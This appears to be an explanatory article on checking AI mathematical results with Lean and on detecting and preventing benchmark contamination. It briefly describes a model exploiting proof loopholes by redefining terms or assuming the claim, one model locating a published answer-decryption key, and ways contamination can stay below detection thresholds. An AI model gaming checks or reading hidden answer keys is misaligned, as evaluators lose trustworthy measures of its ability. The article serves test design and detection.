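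A proof is easy to check when its author writes it for a *proof checker* such as Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the first number as m + m and the second as n + n, then shows that their sum equals (m + n) + (m + n). A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions. A proof that has "clearly" or "by standard arguments" in place of a step fails this check, so no expert has to grade it.

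Lean proofs also have loopholes that a model could exploit. It might redefine "even" so that the claim becomes trivial, or add the claim itself as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which checks that the model has proved the original statement with the original definitions and has used only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, on a separate system that the model can't change.

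One of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled in this way is the first on Bloom's list. Erdős posed it in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7. The six numbers in the first section do not, because two of their subsets add up to 113. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For 3, 5, 6 and 7, the largest number is 7 and 2⁴ is 16, so the fraction is 7/16, or about 44%. The best earlier constructions had reduced the fraction to about 22% for large sets. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

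The Lean proof establishes this even though mathematicians are still working out the ideas behind it. Bloom has found what he considers a more natural way to present the argument. But like any self-checking answer, the proof is easy to copy once it is public.

Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier case where part of an Erdős problem used the word "density" without specifying which kind. An AI agent disproved the claim for one kind and proved it for another, while a third version is still open. For their own test, Bloom reviewed the statements that a program had translated into Lean.

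Writing a correct argument in Lean can also be harder than finding it, especially if the argument relies on theorems that aren't in Lean's library yet. A failure therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

### What can a problem measure if it works only once?

A solution to an open problem is strong evidence of ability if a checker accepts it and nobody has published one before. But we can't infer from a single success how often the system succeeds. Tao complains that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a system has attempted. OpenAI gave more information when it released a large set of results on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The results included full solutions and special cases, and 42% came with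 complete Lean proofs.

A fixed list also lets researchers compare models, as long as all the models attempt it before the solutions are published. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. This score doesn't include the 1931 conjecture because disproving it cost $405.

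The same model can even repeat the test, because it doesn't learn from its earlier attempts. Across the main test and further runs, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. It disproved the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts and solved two others in one of three attempts each. So its two successes in the main test weren't lucky guesses, but the model can easily fail in a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve.

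Comparisons with later models are harder because those models may have seen solutions in training. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* results page (2026). No model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For newer models, Epoch AI suggests excluding any conjecture solved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

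This is fair, but it removes the problems on which the models differed. On the 51 conjectures that remained in October, GPT-6 Astra would score zero, as would the four models it had beaten. A later model that solved three of the 51 would clearly have done something new, but its score wouldn't show how much better it was than GPT-6 Astra, because the older model's successes would no longer count.

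Epoch AI's other collection of open problems isn't designed to produce a score for comparing models. If two models can solve the same problem, the first to do so gets the credit, perhaps only because it was released a month earlier. Failures are also hard to interpret, since Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution that the verifier could accept. The Lean test mostly avoids this difficulty because a model can also succeed by disproving a conjecture.

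Even when a solution is confirmed, it may be unclear whether people or AI solved the problem. In August 2026, Epoch AI credited people with solving a problem that involved finding a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, although they had worked with AI. One of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next month, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions that people would probably not have found without AI but that AI didn't find on its own.

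## Detecting exposure, and publishing a test without its answers

Epoch AI can exclude conjectures whose solutions may be in a newer model's training data, because it knows when each solution appeared and when that data ended. Most tests have been online with their answers for years, and their release dates don't show whether a particular model has trained on them. Researchers can search the training data for the test, if the developer has published it, or look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour.

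### Searching the training data

Developers usually search for shared *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words or tokens that appear in both a test item and a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open language models, describes a typical search. The developers searched their training data for 8-grams from 208 tests, giving more weight to rare phrases, and removed the matching documents for the 18 tests on which they report scores. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. In a collection of ten million documents, that would still be 2,600 matches, nearly twice the number of questions in GSM8K's test set.

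This search can't find reworded or translated questions. "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together" shares no 8-gram with "You pay $1.10 for a ball and a bat", though both questions have the same answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found reworded duplicates of most of the test items it examined in real training data, and standard filters removed few of them. Filters can also have bugs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that the first version of its filter missed a reading-comprehension test because of an error in how the filter prepared the text.

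Outsiders can run similar searches on public web text, which many developers train on. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine for 45.6 terabytes of it. To check a test, the researchers cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as leaked if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the text:

| Test | Filtered web text up to 2022 | One web crawl from January 2025 |
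|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0.9% |

The 10% for AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. MMLU's rate is lower in the second column probably because the older collection covers a decade of crawls. The researchers searched only for the questions, since an answer such as "204" would match many unrelated pages. In the 2025 crawl, 58% of the leaked questions appeared with their exact answers and 30% with no answer. A match therefore doesn't always mean the answer was exposed, and it doesn't show that any particular model trained on the page.

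### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

A case from July 2026 shows how easily reworded questions can go unnoticed. A group of German research institutions had released Soofi S, an open German and English model, along with much of its training data. The revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), discloses that the data included reworded questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in English and machine-translated German.

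The developers meant to use reworded versions of the training sections of 25 standard tests. GPQA has no training section, but the site that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train" by default. The developers' program relied on that label, so it included the test questions.

The exposure was not apparent from the model's scores. During the final part of the main training, its score on a subset of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the questions entered the data. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose even more, by 18.3 points. Outsiders discovered the exposure by reading the published training data. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise on GPQA came from exposure, and the developers have withdrawn the GPQA results.

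They now check every training set against a list of approved files, which addresses the cause. They also added an n-gram search, but it would probably have missed many of these reworded questions.

### Text that the model finds too predictable

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to test the model itself. The most direct evidence of exposure is the model reciting the test, as Qwen2.5 did when it completed mathematics problems from partial text and as coding models did when OpenAI questioned them about bug fixes. But a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it.

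Many detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token in a text, because training on the text raises them. One detector averages these probabilities. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words and a memorised one doesn't.

A model will assign a high probability to a simple, conventional question even if it has never seen it, so a detector needs something to compare that probability with. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three methods that work on whole sets of questions. In one experiment, they used each method 32 times to judge whether a model with known training data had trained on a given set of texts. The model had trained on the texts in half of the cases.

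| Method | What it compares | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspected texts and similar texts the model hasn't seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspected texts and imitations written by another model | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the same set | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC gave a positive result every time, so it was correct only when the model had trained on the texts. Across all the experiments, which covered 25 models, the methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

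LLM Dataset Inference did well because it had a suitable comparison set, which is rarely available for a real test. If the comparison questions are newer or differ in style, that difference can produce a false detection of exposure. One safeguard is to check whether a program can distinguish the two sets using only their text. If it can, the detector's result is not good evidence of exposure. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), detectors based on probabilities do little better than chance when the two sets are properly matched.

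The same paper recommends that test makers set aside a random share of the questions when they write a test and release them separately. Later researchers then have a matched set with little effort, instead of having to write one as Scale AI did with GSM1k.

### When "no evidence of exposure" means little

Even with a good comparison set, a test may be too short for a detector to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma work out how many items a detector needs in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026). Let α be the share of items the model has seen, and let d be the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. To catch exposure 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the detector needs about

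m ≈ (2.49 / (α × d))²

items. If d is 0.5 and the model has seen a tenth of the test, that is about 2,500 items. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would be enough only if the model had seen at least 14% of them. With the 30 problems of one year's AIME, it would have to have seen about 27.

The formula is a rough guide, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable when the sample size it gave was small. But it explains why finding no contamination in a short mathematics exam is weak evidence that there was none. They argue that anyone who reports finding no contamination should also report how much the method could have detected.

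### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren, Meister and colleagues avoid the need for a comparison set in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) by comparing a test with shuffled copies of itself:

1. Join the questions together in their published order and have the model calculate the probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and calculate the probability again. Repeat this 99 times.
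3. Count how many shuffled versions are more probable than the published one.

To a model that has never seen the test, the published order is one of many possible orders, so the chance that the model gives it a higher probability than all 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. Stronger evidence would require many more shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster method. It divides the test into about 50 pieces, shuffles the questions within each piece and checks whether the published order is consistently more probable than the average shuffle.

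To try this out, they trained a small model on text that included ten test sets, seven of them at least ten times each and three only once. The faster version detected all seven repeated sets and none of the others. In a further experiment, a test set had to appear about four times to be detected.

This method has a known false-alarm rate, which most detectors lack, but only if the published order is arbitrary. AIME problems get harder from first to last, so a model might assign that order a higher probability than others without having seen the exam. Oren and colleagues advise test makers to shuffle their questions before publishing them and to say that they did. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. If the training data contained the questions in a different order, on separate pages or reworded, the model may not assign the published order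 a higher probability.

### Reasoning models hide their exposure better

Detection is even harder for models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on such models in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). They first trained a model on half the questions from six tests, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on other questions.

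The table shows how well the four best detectors told the two halves apart. Each number is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (comparison with a reference model) | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Average probability | 75.5% | 61.3% |
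| Least likely tokens (Min-K%) | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Most likely tokens (Max-K%) | 69.8% | 52.4% |

Before the reinforcement learning, the exposed model's average score was 47.2%, 8.8 points above that of a model trained only on clean data. Afterwards it was 45.6%, 5.1 points above that of a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning. More than half of the unfair advantage remained, but the evidence for it was much weaker because the probabilities of the model's answers to seen and unseen questions had become more alike.

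In a second experiment, the researchers trained finished reasoning models on the test questions and worked answers. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but even the detection method LiRA averaged only 58.7% across the three models tested. The models had become about as much more confident on unseen questions as on the ones they had trained on. This suggests they learned something that applies to similar questions, so part of the gain may come from method exposure rather than remembered answers.

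Results for single tests are unreliable. With only 15 seen and 15 unseen AIME problems, chance alone moves a detector's result by about 11 points. The averages over six tests are steadier, and they give good reason to put little weight on a detector that finds no sign a reasoning model has seen the problems.

### Marker strings, encryption and restricted access

Since exposure is hard to detect afterwards, test makers also try to prevent it. The simplest precaution is to put a long random string, called a *canary*, in every file of the test. Developers can discard any training document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has probably trained on one of the files.

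A canary works only if developers look for the code and other people copy it along with the questions. Someone who quotes one question on a forum will usually leave it out. According to *Excess Separability*, four widely used tests, including MATH and MMLU, have no canary.

Encryption keeps the answers out of web crawls, but the people who run the test still need the key. BrowseComp published its key beside the encrypted answers, where Claude Opus 4.6 found it. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer architecture, has stricter rules. Users must request access, the software decrypts the answers only in memory, and any model that helps with grading must run locally or come from a provider that promises not to train on what it receives. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers must also let the QuArch team test their model on unreleased questions.

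Even careful researchers can leak a test by publishing a model's transcripts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used restricted questions without storing their text, but a check before release found 5,669 matching phrases in 198 files because the model had repeated the questions in its reasoning. The paper now releases only derived results openly and restricts access to the transcripts.

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps all scored items private. The plan is to publish 10 to 20 unused grammar items per language so that readers can judge the difficulty without seeing the scored ones.

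### Why a hash doesn't hide a three-digit answer

To let people check an answer without revealing it, test makers might publish a *hash* of the answer. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length and is meant to be one-way, so that the text is hard to recover from the string. Someone who thinks the answer is 204 can hash "204" and see whether the result matches the published string.

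Publishing hashes of the answers to AIME problems reveals the answers. Anyone can hash all 1,000 possible answers in a fraction of a second and use the resulting table to look up the answers to all 30 problems.

The test maker could combine each answer with a different random value before hashing it. If those values are public, the attacker needs a new table for each problem, but that takes only 30,000 hashes in total. A hash function designed to take a second per guess would delay the attacker by at most 17 minutes per problem.

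The random value therefore has to be secret. If it is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values to try for each answer. But without it, honest solvers can't check their answers either. The hashes are still useful, because once the test maker reveals the answers and the random values, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody changed the answer key after seeing the models' answers.

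A better hash wouldn't protect a three-digit answer, because an attacker can use any public procedure that confirms the answer to try all 1,000 possibilities. Self-checking answers, such as the factors of an RSA number, avoid this problem because the test maker doesn't have to publish or even have an answer key. But this protects the answer only until someone finds and posts it.

### A key that limits honest scores to 50%

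In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to publish an answer key that can reveal whether a model has trained on it. Each question has several correct answers, and the test maker randomly picks one as the official answer.

The subset-sum puzzle in the first section would suit this method because it has two solutions. Suppose a test has 100 such puzzles, each with exactly two solutions, and for each one the test maker tosses a coin to decide which solution goes into the key. Even someone who solves every puzzle can't know how the coins fell, so they will match the key on about 50. An honest solver would score 65 or more by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so a score that high is strong evidence of exposure to the key. If a question has only one correct answer, the test maker can create a second by letting solvers choose whether to add 0 or 1 to the result.

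With k equally valid answers, the ceiling is 1/k. The check needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities or training data. It can work even if the model trained on reworded questions, as long as they came with the official answers.

It can miss a good deal of exposure, though. If a model remembers a share e of the key and can solve a share p of the other puzzles, its expected score with two valid answers is

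s = e + (1 − e)p/2.

A model with an ability of 0.60 that has memorized a fifth of the key scores 0.44, which is below the 50% ceiling and so wouldn't raise suspicion. It would have to memorize about 29% of the key to reach the ceiling. A dishonest developer could also keep the model's score below 50%, so the method is better at detecting accidental exposure than cheating. The key also still reveals one full solution to every puzzle.

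The method also makes models harder to compare. Abilities of 0.80 and 0.60 become scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 4.5 times as many questions.

### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping the questions private stops models from training on them directly, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato describe four other ways a test can be contaminated in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026). A model may have read the published source of a question, such as the case report behind a medical question. It may have learned the outcome of an event that the question asks it to predict, or practised on very similar questions. It may also find the answer during the test. Each reported score also reveals a little about a private test, a problem that the Ladder reduces.

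*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of 60 tests as highly saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably separate the five best models. Older tests and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculated the uncertainty as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%. Their index, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts 0.7 as high, treats the test as having 20 questions and gives 0.86. With all 400 questions, it would give 0.05. When they recalculated the index using the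 real numbers of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the ranking of the tests changed little.

The comparison of public and private tests has a more basic weakness, because only four of the 60 tests were private. If privacy cut the share of tests that become saturated from half to a quarter, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and privacy would seem not to help. The study gives no evidence that privacy helps, but it could easily have missed a large benefit.

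Saturation also doesn't measure contamination. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a test can become saturated because models have mastered the task, and keeping the test private doesn't prevent that. Offline programs reached high scores even on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. A test can also be contaminated without being saturated. Phi-2's inflated score on GSM8K was only 57%.
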